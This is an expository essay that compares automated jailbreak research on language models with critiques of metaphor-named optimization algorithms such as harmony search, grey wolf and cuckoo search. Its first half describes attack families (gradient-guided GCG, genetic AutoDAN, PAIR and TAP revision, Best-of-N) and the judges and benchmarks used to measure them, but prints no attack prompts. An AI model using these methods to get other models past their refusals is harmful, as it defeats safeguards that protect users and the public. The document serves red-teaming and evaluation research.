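# Jailbreak research and the critique of metaphor-named optimization algorithms

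## How optimization algorithms and automated jailbreaks search

A metaheuristic is a general method for finding good solutions by guided trial and error, without a guarantee of finding the best one. Engineers use metaheuristics on problems too large to check exhaustively, such as planning delivery routes and factory schedules. Some of these methods take their names and vocabulary from a natural or social process, such as wolves hunting, bats navigating by echo, or musicians improvising together. *Mitigating Metaphors* (Lones, 2020) puts the number of nature-inspired algorithms since 2000 at well over a hundred. Several optimization researchers have sharply criticized metaphor-named algorithms, arguing that many of them repeat older methods in new words and earned their reputation in unfair experiments.

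Automated jailbreaks are a newer kind of search. A jailbreak attack changes a prompt, or a model's settings, so that a language model answers a request it would otherwise refuse. In an automated attack, a computer searches for that change. Researchers use such attacks to find a model's weaknesses before someone else does, a practice called red teaming. New attacks appear often, each with a name, a success rate, and usually a table in which it beats its predecessors. Critics of metaphor-named algorithms describe a similar pattern, but whether the faults are the same depends on how the two kinds of search work.

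### Candidates, scores and evaluations

An optimization problem consists of a set of possible answers and a way to score them. For example, a delivery company might want the shortest route for a van that must visit 20 addresses. Each order of visiting them is a candidate solution, and all the orders together form the search space. The objective function assigns each candidate a number, here the total driving distance. Calculating that number for one candidate is one function evaluation. There are about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orders, so a computer that evaluated a million per second would need about 77,000 years to try them all.

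Exact algorithms avoid most of this work by ruling out large groups of candidates at once. They can easily handle 20 addresses, but they are too slow for many larger problems. Heuristics give up the guarantee of the best answer to return a decent one in reasonable time (Sörensen, *Metaheuristics*, 2013). The operations researcher Fred Glover coined the word "metaheuristic" in 1986. *A History of Metaheuristics* (Sörensen, Sevaux and Glover, 2017) defines it as a problem-independent framework that supplies strategies for building heuristics, and notes that people also use the word for a specific algorithm built on such a framework. Sörensen once compared the general sense to a cooking style, but later conceded that a general recipe, such as one for a pasta dish, was a better comparison.

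Many metaheuristics treat the objective function as a black box. The algorithm submits a candidate and receives a number, with no other information about the problem. *COCO* (Hansen, Auger and colleagues, 2016), a platform for comparing such optimizers, measures time as the number of function evaluations an algorithm needs before it first reaches a preset target value. This count does not depend on the computer or the programming language. In COCO, a *problem* is one specific function on which an algorithm runs, and a *suite* is a collection of problems, typically between twenty and a hundred.

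### Four standard ways to choose the next candidate

Black-box methods differ mostly in how they use the scores so far to choose the next candidate. Each method has to balance intensification, which means searching near good candidates already found, against diversification, which means searching elsewhere in case there are better ones.

Random search relies entirely on diversification. It draws each candidate independently from the whole search space and keeps the best one. Scores don't affect later draws, so a method that learns from its scores ought to do better, which makes random search a natural baseline.

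In the early form that Sörensen and colleagues describe, the evolution strategy keeps a single candidate, the parent. The algorithm makes a randomly changed copy of the parent, evaluates the copy, and keeps the better of the two as the next parent. Later versions keep several parents and produce several changed copies per round, but the loop is the same.

A genetic algorithm works on a population of candidates. It selects some of them, favoring those with good scores. It then combines parts of two candidates into a new one (crossover), changes some of the results at random (mutation), and discards poor candidates to make room. For the van, crossover might take the first ten stops from one route and add the remaining stops in the order in which another route visits them. John Holland's 1975 work established the combination of a population with crossover. It also brought in the biological vocabulary,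 in which a candidate is an "individual" or "chromosome" and its score is its "fitness". Lones points out that a mutation is what specialists in local search call a move. Both vocabularies remain in wide use.

Particle swarm optimization, which Russell Eberhart and James Kennedy introduced in 1995, is for problems whose candidates are lists of numbers, so that each candidate is a point in space. Several points, the particles, move through the space at once. Each has a position *x* and a velocity *v*, and each keeps a record of the best position it has visited, *p*. The swarm shares a record of the best position that any particle has found, *g*. The survey *Particle Swarm Optimization* (2018) gives the standard update from one step *t* to the next:

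$$v(t+1) = \omega\, v(t) + r_1 C_1\,(p - x(t)) + r_2 C_2\,(g - x(t))$$

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1)$$

The first term carries over part of the old velocity, and the inertia weight ω sets how much. The second term pulls the particle back toward the best position it has found, and the third pulls it toward the best position the swarm has found. The constants *C*<sub>1</sub> and *C*<sub>2</sub> set the strength of these two pulls, and *r*<sub>1</sub> and *r*<sub>2</sub> are random numbers redrawn at every step.

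For example, suppose the objective is to minimize (*x* − 3)², which is lowest at *x* = 3, and a particle is at 10 with velocity −1. Its own best position so far is 8, and the swarm's is 4. With ω = 0.7, both strengths at 1.5, and random draws of 0.4 and 0.6, the new velocity is −0.7 − 1.2 − 5.4 = −7.3, which takes the particle past the swarm's best position to 2.7. The score there is 0.09, compared with 1 at position 4, so 2.7 becomes the best position for both the particle and the swarm. From the next step on, the update pulls every particle toward it.

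Published versions of the update rule differ in detail. *Mean-field particle swarm optimization* (2021) omits the inertia weight, which is equivalent to setting ω to 1, and uses a separate random number for each coordinate. These differences matter to the charge of repetition because Camacho Villalon, Stützle and Dorigo (2020) argue that the grey wolf, firefly and bat algorithms restate the ideas behind the rule.

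### Refusals, attacks and judges

A language model first learns to continue text by training on a very large and varied collection of it. Developers then train it to behave as an assistant, which includes teaching it what not to do. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and the training makes answers like the preferred ones more probable. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) notes that such procedures often give a model a refusal mechanism, by which it identifies a request as harmful and declines. The study compared six families of models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters and found no relation between size and resistance to attack within a family. Resistance differed widely between families, which suggests that it comes from training data and procedure.

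Refusal training draws no sharp line between harmful and harmless requests, and a trained model can refuse harmless ones or comply with harmful ones. In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) gave two open models of the time 100 harmless requests on sensitive topics. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of them, and Vicuna refused 9%. Many deployed systems add separate filters that screen the model's inputs and outputs, so an attack on a commercial chatbot may have to get past several defenses.

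In an attack, the model under attack is the target model. A request is one harmful task from a test set, before any attack changes its wording. Some attacks employ a second model, the attacker model, to write or revise prompts. A judge, which may be a rule, a model or a person, decides whether the target model's response counts as a success. Chao and colleagues put the task in one line:

$$\text{find } P \text{ such that } \mathrm{JUDGE}(\mathrm{LLM}(P),\, G) = \text{True}$$

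Here *P* is a prompt of any length, LLM(*P*) is the target model's response to it, and *G* is the harmful goal. A target call is one run of the target model to produce such a response. JailbreakBench and HarmBench fix the target model's settings so that the same prompt always yields the same response. Chatbots in ordinary use usually pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may be refused on one try and answered on the next.

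The earliest judges were lists of phrases typical of refusals, and a response that contained none of them counted as a success. Later judges were models trained to classify responses, or general-purpose models given written grading instructions. The software package *AdversariaLLM* (2025) comes with a companion that implements 13 judges from earlier papers. Each reflects a decision about what counts as success. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if it is a clear attempt at the harmful task, even if, for example, its code has errors, because they want to measure whether the safeguards held, not how capable the model is. For requests to reproduce copyrighted text, they use a stricter test, a program that checks whether the text itself appears.

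The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which the judge reports a success. In one of the 2024 tests by Chao and colleagues, an attack on GPT-4 succeeded, according to their judge, on 34 of 100 requests, an ASR of 34%. HarmBench's formula has the same form but starts from a single request *y*, for which the attack produces *N* prompts *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>N</sub>:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c(f(x_i),\, y)$$

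The target model is *f*, and the judge *c* returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. With one prompt per request, averaging the judge's scores over all requests gives the share of requests that succeeded. With several prompts per request, it gives the average success rate of a prompt, which can be far lower than the share of requests for which at least one prompt worked.

Three request sets recur throughout the literature. AdvBench appeared in 2023 together with one of the first automated attacks. Mazeika and colleagues created HarmBench in response to inconsistent evaluation, having found at least nine different ways of evaluating attacks in ten earlier papers on automated attacks. HarmBench has 510 requests, 400 of them text only and 110 with an image, in seven categories of harm from cybercrime to harassment. Of the 510, 100 are for developing methods and 410 are for testing. JailbreakBench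 has 100 requests in ten categories that follow OpenAI's usage policies. The sets overlap, with 18% of JailbreakBench coming from AdvBench and another 27% from HarmBench and a related competition.

### Families of automated attack

*Against The Achilles' Heel* (Lin, Mu and colleagues, 2025) treats automated jailbreaking as a search problem and divides each method into a state space, a search goal and a search operation. The state space contains either whole prompts or only suffixes added to a prompt. The goal may be direct, meaning a response that a judge considers harmful, or a proxy that is easier to compute. The operation turns the current prompt into the next one and, of the three parts, corresponds most closely to the rules of a metaheuristic.

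Attacks also differ in the access they need. HarmBench distinguishes access to the model's parameters (white-box), the ability to send prompts and read responses (black-box), and no access at all during the search, when the attacker develops prompts on one model and tries them on another. By search operation, the main families are these:

- Gradient-guided search, as in GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), uses the model's internal derivatives to find promising substitutions in a prompt, and so requires its parameters.
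- Genetic search, as in AutoDAN, recombines and mutates a population of prompts; in its original form it also needs the model's internals.
- In PAIR and TAP an attacker model revises the prompt in the light of the target model's responses, TAP along several branches at once. Black-box access is enough.
- Random variation, as in Best-of-N, sends many randomly altered versions of a request and also works with black-box access.
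- Fixed hand-written templates involve no search when the attack takes place, only the insertion of a request into a text that someone found to work earlier.

The names can be ambiguous. Lin and colleagues found several different algorithms called AutoDAN and had to add suffixes to tell them apart. The families also overlap, since a genetic search may start from hand-written templates and use a language model to make the mutations.

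Some jailbreak attacks don't search the way an optimizer does. In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations*, Zhou, Sun and Meng sort 43 jailbreak methods by whether they send one prompt, refine it over several rounds or run separate attempts in parallel. They label 25 as iterative, either alone or with another label. Most of the rest apply a fixed transformation once. For those, the comparison with metaheuristics holds only if one counts the search people did beforehand, and hardly anyone records how much effort that search took.

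The computation required varies enormously between families of attack. In its default configuration, GCG runs 500 steps with 512 trial substitutions each, or 256,000 model queries per request. Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on a data-center graphics processor to produce a single prompt against a model with 7 billion parameters. PAIR, in the setting that Chao and colleagues used, runs 30 parallel lines of revision for at most three rounds, so it makes at most 90 calls to the target model, though it also has to run the attacker model. These query counts aren't directly comparable, because most of GCG's queries only score a trial prompt and never generate a full response. *AdversariaLLM* therefore tracks the computation used to find a prompt separately from the computation used to sample responses to it, and contrasts GCG, which uses nearly all of its computation on finding the prompt,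 with Best-of-N, which uses nearly all of it on sampling.

### Where the two searches correspond

Most parts of the two searches correspond if we divide one as Lin and colleagues do and describe the other in the terms of Hansen and colleagues.

| Part of the search | Optimization | Automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| What varies | Candidate solution, such as a route or a list of numbers | Prompt, or an addition to it |
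| Search space | All permitted candidates | All texts, of any length |
| One problem | One specific function | One request put to one target model |
| Collection of problems | Suite | Request set, such as HarmBench |
| One trial | Function evaluation | Target call, followed by a verdict from the judge |
| Source of the score | Objective function | Judge, or a proxy goal during the search |
| Rule for the next trial | Random draw, mutation, crossover, velocity update | Gradient-guided substitution, mutation, crossover, revision by an attacker model, random variation |
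| Success on one problem | Reaching the target value | A positive verdict from the judge |
| Cost | Number of function evaluations | Target calls, attacker-model calls, computation |
| Usual summary | Evaluations needed, or best value found | Attack success rate |

Some optimization algorithms are easier to apply to text than others. Crossover and mutation need little change, but the particle swarm update subtracts one position from another, and there is no obvious way to subtract one sentence from another. Gradients are also hard to apply, because they describe the effect of very small changes, and the smallest possible change to a prompt swaps one piece of text for another. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this kind of optimization extremely inefficient and close to random search, and add that human experts often produced the best attacks.

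The main difference is where the score comes from. An optimizer can usually compute the quality of a solution exactly, as when it adds up the length of a route. Some test suites include noisy problems, but their designers know the function underneath the noise. Success was about as clear in older research on attacking machine learning systems. An attack on an image classifier succeeded if it changed the pixels by no more than a set amount and the classifier gave the wrong label. But Rando and colleagues point out that "harmful" has no formal definition. A person or a program has to judge each response to a jailbreak, and judges err and disagree.

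This affects the search as well as the final count. A yes-or-no verdict offers little guidance, since nearly all early attempts get a "no" and nothing indicates which came closest. Many attacks therefore maximize a proxy score that tends to rise as the model comes nearer to complying, and use the judge only at the end. Others consult a judge at every step, and the search may settle on prompts that exploit the judge's mistakes. For this reason, HarmBench provides one classifier for use during the search and reserves another for the final score, while JailbreakBench doesn't allow submitted attacks to use its judge at all. The optimizer routing the van doesn't need this precaution, because the distance that guides its search is the same distance the owner cares about.

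## How metaphor-named algorithms were traced to older methods

### Metaphors that brought new ideas

Several of the standard metaheuristics began as metaphors and gave researchers something they did not have before. Simulated annealing, which Scott Kirkpatrick and two colleagues introduced in 1983, takes its name from the slow cooling of molten metal or glass. As the material cools, its atoms settle into low-energy positions, and some reheating frees atoms that have become stuck. In the algorithm, a candidate corresponds to an arrangement of atoms and its score to their energy. The algorithm makes a random change to the candidate and always keeps the change if the score improves. What was new is that it sometimes keeps a change for the worse, which lets the search leave a solution that no small change can improve. The usual rule accepts such a change with probability

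$$P = e^{-\Delta/T}$$

where Δ is the amount by which the score gets worse and *T* is the "temperature", a parameter that the algorithm lowers as the search goes on. For the delivery van, a change that adds 2 kilometers to the route has a 37% chance of acceptance at *T* = 2 and a 2% chance at *T* = 0.5. The rule makes sense to someone who has never heard of metallurgy.

The evolution metaphor introduced several parts at once, including the population, selection and crossover. Sörensen calls it by far the most successful metaphor in the field and says it gave researchers a toolkit whose parts they could mix and match. Ant colony optimization, from Marco Dorigo's 1992 thesis, added a shared memory of which pieces of a solution tend to do well. Each "ant" builds a complete solution step by step. For the van, the algorithm stores a number, the "pheromone", for every pair of addresses. After each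 round, it raises the numbers for pairs that are adjacent in short routes, which makes the next ants more likely to choose those legs. Each number therefore combines results from many routes, whereas a genetic algorithm stores whole routes.

For a while, these methods seemed to promise an optimizer that would work on almost any problem. Mathematicians proved that simulated annealing is certain to find the best solution, but only if it runs for an infinite time. Genetic algorithms were supposed to find good fragments of solutions and spread them through the population, which works only if the problem has such fragments and crossover does not keep breaking them up. Sörensen writes that by the late 1990s it was clear that methods that exploit a problem's structure almost always beat methods that treat it as a black box. Researchers still kept introducing new metaphors. In a 1997 book, Fred Glover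 sarcastically expressed surprise that nobody had yet based a method on bees, and three bee algorithms appeared between 2004 and 2006.

### Inspiration and justification

Sörensen opens his critique with an imaginary *Nature* article that proposes a "food-based" theory of particle physics, in which quarks are meat, leptons are vegetables and the Higgs boson is salt. Physicists would reject it because it only renames a theory they already have. He argues that optimization journals publish equivalent papers every year.

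Sörensen does not object to algorithms inspired by nature, and he accepts that a metaphor can lead to a good idea, as annealing did. But an algorithm's origin has no bearing on whether it is new or whether it works. Showing that it is new requires comparing it with earlier algorithms, and showing that it works requires experiments or an explanation of why it suits a certain kind of problem. In his account, the field went from using metaphors as inspiration to using them as justification, in place of both kinds of support.

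Often the metaphor doesn't describe the algorithm. Harmony search borrows its terms from jazz, but its "musicians" draw notes from a uniform random distribution, unlike real musicians. The salp swarm algorithm is named after small sea animals that form long chains, and its original paper derives the movement of the animals behind the leader from Newton's laws. Castelli, Manzoni and colleagues (2021), in *Salp Swarm Optimization*, found that the derivation computes acceleration as the final velocity divided by the initial velocity. Acceleration is the change in velocity divided by time, so Newton's laws don't support this rule. Castelli and colleagues also found a mistake in the published formula that makes one of its two cases impossible. The accompanying code avoids the problem by using a different threshold, but several later papers copied the faulty formula.

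Sörensen attributes the acceptance of such papers partly to their vocabulary. A reviewer who reads that a new harmony "sounds better" than those in the harmony memory must work out that this means a better objective value than the stored candidates have before judging whether the method is new. He also blames incentives. Simulated annealing and ant colonies had made their inventors famous, and others hoped for the same. Journals rewarded whoever reported the best results, a contest that Edmund Burke and colleagues named the "up-the-wall game" because its only goal is to get higher up the wall than the others. Papers that explained why a method works were returned with the complaint that the method did not match the best known results. Because there was no agreed testing procedure, researchers could also tune a method until it did well on the standard test problems. Sörensen adds that the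 new methods were most common in applied fields at some distance from the core of optimization, such as the design of water networks, and suggests that newcomers there were overwhelmed by them.

All this is plausible, but Sörensen argues from examples and his own experience of the field. He did not compare accepted papers with rejected ones or count what reviewers asked for. The claim that particular algorithms repeat older ones is better supported, because anyone can check it by comparing the two procedures.

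### Harmony search as an evolution strategy

Zong Woo Geem and two colleagues introduced harmony search in 2001. The algorithm stores a set of candidate solutions and builds one new candidate at a time, variable by variable. For each variable, it usually copies the value from a randomly chosen stored candidate and sometimes shifts it slightly. Occasionally it instead draws a value from the whole permitted range. The finished candidate replaces the worst stored one if it is better.

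Weyland (2010) compared this procedure with evolution strategies and concluded that harmony search is a special case of them. The relevant version is the (μ + 1) evolution strategy. It keeps μ parents, produces one new candidate per round, and then discards the worst of the μ + 1. Ingo Rechenberg had proposed it in 1973, almost 30 years before harmony search. The parts match as follows:

| Harmony search | Standard description | Evolution strategy |
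|---|---|---|
| Harmony | Candidate solution | Individual |
| Note, or pitch | Value of one variable | Value of one variable |
| Harmony memory | Stored candidates | Population of μ parents |
| Taking a note from memory | Copying a value from a stored candidate | Discrete recombination |
| Pitch adjustment | Small random change to a value | Mutation |
| Random selection of a note | New value from the whole range | Mutation with a large step |
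| Updating the memory | Dropping the worst of μ + 1 candidates | Survival selection |

Suppose the memory holds three candidates with two variables each: (2, 7), (3, 5) and (6, 1). Harmony search might take the 3 from the second candidate and the 7 from the first, then adjust the 7 to 7.2. An evolution strategy would produce the same result, (3, 7.2), by recombining those two parents and mutating one value.

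In a second article, *A critical analysis of the harmony search algorithm*, Weyland (2015) formally proved that every version of harmony search is also an evolution strategy, and concluded that the best harmony search therefore cannot outperform the best evolution strategy. This leaves open whether a particular evolution strategy, with particular settings, will beat a well-tuned harmony search on a given problem.

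Geem replied in 2010 that evolution strategies arose for problems with continuous variables, whereas he had designed harmony search for discrete ones. He compared the two algorithms to Haydn and Mozart, who both used sonata form but were different composers. He also wrote that he had looked for the (μ + 1) form on Wikipedia and not found it. Sörensen quotes this as an inadvertent admission that Geem did not know the literature. When Geem consulted an introduction to the subject, he found a (μ + 1) strategy that picks two parents at random and recombines them, which harmony search never does.

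The last objection is the most substantial because it concerns what the algorithms do, but evolution strategies do not have to use two parents. *An analysis of why cuckoo search does not bring any novel ideas* (Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle, 2022) lists "global" recombination, in which a new candidate can draw on the whole population, among the common forms. Harmony search takes its values the same way. The difference in original purpose may explain how someone reinvented the method in good faith, but it does not make the steps different.

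Geem's broader defense was that all metaheuristics combine global and local search, so some resemblance is inevitable, and that an algorithm should survive because it is fit, not because it is novel. He returned to this defense several years later. Saka, Hasancebi and Geem (2016), in *Metaheuristics in structural optimization and discussions on harmony search algorithm*, argue that if a method gives engineers efficient and robust tools, it hardly matters which metaphor it comes from. Defending the method this way means giving up the claim to novelty and relying entirely on performance, and therefore on the fairness of the experiments. Weyland's first article had little effect on the method's popularity. Weyland got somewhat over 500 results when he searched Google Scholar for "harmony search" in 2010, and Sörensen got almost 3,000 two years later.

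### The grey wolf optimizer in standard terms

The grey wolf optimizer, published by Seyedali Mirjalili and two colleagues in 2014, is harder to trace than harmony search because no single older algorithm contains all of it. It moves a population of candidates through the search space, and in each round the three best candidates determine where the others go. In the metaphor, these three are the alpha, beta and delta wolves, which direct the pack's hunt.

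Camacho-Villalón, Dorigo and Stützle (2022), in *Exposing the grey wolf, moth-flame, whale, firefly, bat, and antlion algorithms*, rewrite the update without wolves. For a problem with one variable, a candidate at position *x* moves as follows:

$$s_k = b_k - \varphi\,(2r_k - 1)\,\lvert 2q_k b_k - x \rvert \qquad (k = 1, 2, 3)$$

$$x_{\text{new}} = \frac{s_1 + s_2 + s_3}{3}$$

The positions of the three best candidates are *b*<sub>1</sub>, *b*<sub>2</sub> and *b*<sub>3</sub>. The *r*<sub>k</sub> and *q*<sub>k</sub> are random numbers between 0 and 1, and φ is a control parameter that falls steadily from 2 to 0 over the run. The algorithm adds or subtracts a random amount from each *b*<sub>k</sub> to get a point *s*<sub>k</sub>, then moves the candidate being updated to the average of the three points.

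Let the leaders be at 2, 3 and 4 and the candidate at 10, and suppose that φ is 1. If all three *q*<sub>k</sub> happen to be 0.5, the terms between the bars are 8, 7 and 6. If the *r*<sub>k</sub> are 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5, the three points are

$$s_1 = 2 - 4 = -2, \qquad s_2 = 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, \qquad s_3 = 4 - 0 = 4$$

and the candidate moves to their average, about 2.83. When φ reaches 0, the random terms vanish. The three points are then simply 2, 3 and 4, and the new position is their mean, exactly 3. This is true wherever the candidate was before, so every candidate that follows these leaders lands on the same spot.

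The formula becomes simpler still if one looks at the factor 2*r*<sub>k</sub> − 1. It is as likely to be negative as positive, and its average is zero. The average destination is therefore 3 at every stage of the run, and φ only controls how widely the new positions scatter around it. For the candidate at 10, the standard deviation of the new position is about 4.8 when φ is 2, about 2.4 when φ is 1, and 0 at the end. In plain words, the grey wolf optimizer sends each candidate to the average of the three best, plus random noise that shrinks over time. (The noise also depends on where zero lies, because 2*q*<sub>k</sub> multiplies the leader's position itself, and this can help the algorithm on test problems whose best solution is at zero.)

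Camacho-Villalón and colleagues set this beside a 2011 version of particle swarm optimization (PSO), which also averages three points. One is the particle's current position. The other two lie in the direction of its own best position *p* and of the best position *l* that any particle in its neighborhood has found:

$$P = x + C_1 r_1 (p - x), \qquad L = x + C_2 r_2 (l - x), \qquad c = \frac{x + P + L}{3}$$

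The algorithm then draws a random point no farther from the center *c* than *x* is, and adds what remains of the old velocity. For a particle at 10 with *p* = 8, *l* = 4, both strengths at 1.5 and random draws of 0.4 and 0.6, the points are 10, 8.8 and 4.6. Their center *c* is 7.8, so the random point lies between 5.6 and 10.

Both rules average three points computed from known positions. In PSO each particle uses its own history and that of its neighbors, which keeps the swarm spread out, whereas in the grey wolf optimizer all the "wolves" follow the same three leaders. The grey wolf optimizer also has no velocity, and it moves a candidate straight to the average instead of to a random point around it. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues trace these features to another group of PSO variants, from 2008, which have no velocity and combine the positions of selected particles.

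They conclude that the grey wolf optimizer "is PSO". This claim is looser than Weyland's about harmony search, since no choice of settings turns the 2011 version of PSO into the grey wolf rule. The rule could equally be classed as an evolution strategy, where averaging several parents is called intermediate recombination and adding random noise is called mutation. It is debatable which older family the algorithm belongs to, but its parts had all been published before 2014.

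The wolf metaphor also contributed little to the design. In Camacho-Villalón and colleagues' reconstruction, the first version of the algorithm lacked the term with φ, and Mirjalili and colleagues added it after finding that the algorithm tended to get stuck. They explained the term as wolves spreading out to look for better prey, but their paper does not list searching for prey among the phases of the hunt.

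### Six animals and a cuckoo

The analysis of the grey wolf optimizer is one of six in the same article. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues chose highly cited algorithms for optimizing continuous variables from the Evolutionary Computation Bestiary, an online catalog. They asked whether each metaphor brought useful ideas for solving optimization problems, and whether those ideas were new to the field at the time. For each algorithm, they described how it worked in standard terms, matched its parts to earlier methods, and then discussed the animal metaphor. The six algorithms had about 28,000 citations in total by June 2022.

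| Algorithm | Citations | Older parts | Remaining difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey wolf (2014) | 8,468 | Averaging rules from two kinds of PSO | All candidates follow the same three leaders |
| Whale (2016) | 5,407 | Rules of the grey wolf and moth-flame algorithms | Switches between the rules partly at random |
| Bat (2010) | 5,201 | PSO without the pull toward a particle's own best; falling acceptance probability from simulated annealing | Uses the probability differently |
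| Firefly (2009) | 4,317 | PSO variants without velocity, with many neighbors, and with exponential weights | Weights depend on distance, not on difference in score |
| Moth-flame (2015) | 2,376 | PSO with exponential weights; selection by rank from evolutionary algorithms | The exact way of pairing candidates by rank |
| Antlion (2015) | 2,096 | Evolution strategy with several parents | Mutation comes before recombination |

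The bat algorithm matches one older method convincingly and another less so. It moves a candidate in two ways. The first is the standard particle swarm update with ω set to 1 and *C*<sub>1</sub> set to 0, which removes one term. The second tries a random point near the best position found so far and accepts it with a probability that falls over time. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues trace this to simulated annealing, and the formula that lowers the probability is indeed an annealing formula. But annealing was new because it used its probability to accept changes for the worse. The bat algorithm does nearly the opposite, since it accepts a new point only if it is better than the best so far, and sometimes rejects it even then.

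The antlion optimizer is the clearest case of needless complication. To change a candidate slightly, it simulates a long random walk of +1 and −1 steps for each variable and rescales the result. The sum of many such steps approximately follows a normal distribution, so drawing a single normally distributed number, as evolution strategies had done for decades, would serve the same purpose with far less computation.

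Camacho-Villalón and colleagues conclude that none of the six algorithms contains a new idea. The evidence supports this at the level of ideas, though they acknowledge small differences. For example, they know of no earlier PSO variant that pairs candidates by rank exactly as the moth-flame algorithm does. The antlion optimizer came about 35 years after the evolution strategy it resembles, but the firefly algorithm came out in 2009 and the methods closest to it date from 2004 to 2008. That shorter gap makes it more plausible that the firefly algorithm's ideas were developed independently.

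Researchers can also compare two algorithms by running them and checking whether they behave alike. *Framework for identifying the equivalence between Nature-Inspired Metaheuristics* (2026) uses statistical measures of similarity and machine-learning classifiers trained to tell the algorithms apart. It found that an accelerated version of PSO and a version of the firefly algorithm were strongly equivalent, although they started from different metaphors. This fits the match that Camacho-Villalón and colleagues had made by reading the formulas. A behavioral test covers only the problems on which someone runs it, but it does not depend on a reader's judgment of which formulas count as the same.

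In their article on cuckoo search, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues added a third criterion, sound motivation. To meet it, the natural process must either optimize something or contain parts that make effective design choices, and the algorithm must actually represent the process. Xin-She Yang and Suash Deb had introduced cuckoo search in 2009, inspired by the way some cuckoos lay their eggs in other birds' nests. By early 2022 their two main papers had almost 8,700 citations. The code that Yang made public repeats three steps:

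1. It changes every candidate by adding random numbers from a Lévy distribution, which produces mostly small steps and now and then a very large one.
2. It compares each changed candidate with the original and keeps the better of the two.
3. It alters some variables of each candidate by adding a random fraction of the difference between two other candidates.

Without the third step, the algorithm is an evolution strategy of a type that dates from 1981, and researchers had used Lévy distributions for mutation since 2002. The third step comes from differential evolution, a 1997 method that builds new candidates from the differences between existing ones. The only unusual feature is that recombination comes last, so the code has to evaluate every candidate twice per round, which Camacho-Villalón and colleagues consider a waste of computing time.

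They also found that the published description of cuckoo search and the code are different algorithms. In the description, each round changes one randomly chosen candidate, and the result can replace another candidate picked at random. In the code, every candidate changes, and the result can replace only its own earlier version. Someone who programs cuckoo search from the paper will therefore get different results from someone who downloads the code, but both will report them under the same name. Cuckoo behavior doesn't explain either version. The published rule that the best nests survive into the next generation comes from evolutionary algorithms, and nothing in the account of cuckoo behavior selects for the best nests.

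The criterion of sound motivation is the most open to dispute. A method could work well even if its author misunderstood how cuckoos behave, and the error would then affect only the explanation of the method. The matches to the 1981 and 1997 methods would hold without this criterion.

### Biogeography and its genetic relative

Dan Simon, who introduced biogeography-based optimization in 2008, did much of the work of tracing it to older methods himself. He modeled the algorithm on the movement of species between islands. Lones describes it without the island metaphor. In each round, the algorithm replaces parts of a candidate with copies from other candidates, and better candidates are more likely to be copied from. It then makes small random changes, mostly to the poorer candidates. Lones sees similarities to a genetic algorithm with more than two parents.

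In 2011, Simon and three colleagues analyzed the relation and found that the method is "a generalization of a genetic algorithm with global uniform recombination", a kind of algorithm that dates from the 1960s. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues quote this finding and use the case to show that even a well-motivated and carefully translated metaphor can result in a known method.

Weyland found that harmony search is a special case of evolution strategies, so it can do nothing that they cannot. Biogeography-based optimization instead generalizes the older genetic algorithm, which is one of its settings, and its other settings may do something new. Experiments are needed to show whether they do anything useful. Simon's analysis also shows that the developers of a metaphor-named algorithm, who usually know its details best, can examine its relation to older methods themselves.

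Lones covers many more algorithms in less detail and words his comparisons more cautiously. The similarities he describes give readers a place to start but don't prove equivalence. He calls the 2006 bees algorithm similar to an evolution strategy whose changes get smaller over time. In his view, Big Bang-Big Crunch, also from 2006, is a simple example of an estimation of distribution algorithm, which draws new candidates from a probability distribution fitted to earlier ones.

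### The appeal to "no free lunch"

Papers that introduce metaphor-named algorithms often cite a mathematical result as their reason for proposing another one. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved what they called the no-free-lunch theorems. For a finite search space, the central result is that any two search algorithms *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub> satisfy

$$\sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d_m \mid f, m, a_2)$$

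where *f* runs over all possible objective functions and *d*<sub>m</sub> is the list of scores that an algorithm has seen after evaluating *m* different candidates. Averaged over all functions, every algorithm is equally likely to see any given list of scores, so none performs better than another.

For example, if three candidates each score either 0 or 1, there are eight possible objective functions. A method that evaluates two different candidates will find a 1 on six of the eight, whichever two it picks and whether or not it uses the first score to choose the second. When all eight functions are equally likely, one candidate's score carries no information about the others.

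Camacho-Villalón and colleagues quote several papers that treat the no free lunch theorems as a reason to propose new algorithms, arguing that because no algorithm is best for every problem, there is always room for another. The grey wolf paper says the theorems keep the field active and motivated its own attempt to develop a new algorithm. The antlion paper says they allow researchers to propose new algorithms, and a 2021 paper makes a similar case for an algorithm inspired by Ali Baba and the forty thieves.

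The critics object, first, that the theorems rest on assumptions that seldom hold in practice. Real problems are not a random draw from all possible functions, because in most of them similar candidates have similar scores. For example, two delivery routes that differ only in the order of two neighboring stops score about the same. Second, Camacho-Villalón and colleagues cite work by Anne Auger and Olivier Teytaud showing that the theorems do not carry over to continuous search spaces, and all three quoted papers propose algorithms for continuous problems.

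The other objection would hold even if the theorems applied. If all algorithms have the same average performance, a new one does no better on average than random search, so the theorems give no reason to expect a wolf-inspired algorithm to outperform existing methods. A defender can make the more modest claim that different problems suit different methods and that researchers therefore need a variety of them. Sörensen would agree, since he thinks asking which of two metaheuristics is better makes no more sense than asking whether a motorcycle is faster than a car. But an algorithm that repeats an older one in different words doesn't add to that variety, and anyone who defends a new algorithm this way has to say which problems it suits and what feature of those problems it exploits.

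### Old parts in new combinations

The best argument for some of these algorithms is that a combination of known parts can still be useful. Cuckoo search combines an evolution strategy with a step from differential evolution, and the bat algorithm adds an acceptance rule to a simplified particle swarm. Camacho-Villalón and colleagues judge novelty by whether the ideas are new, so a combination can fail their test and still solve some problems better than its parts do separately.

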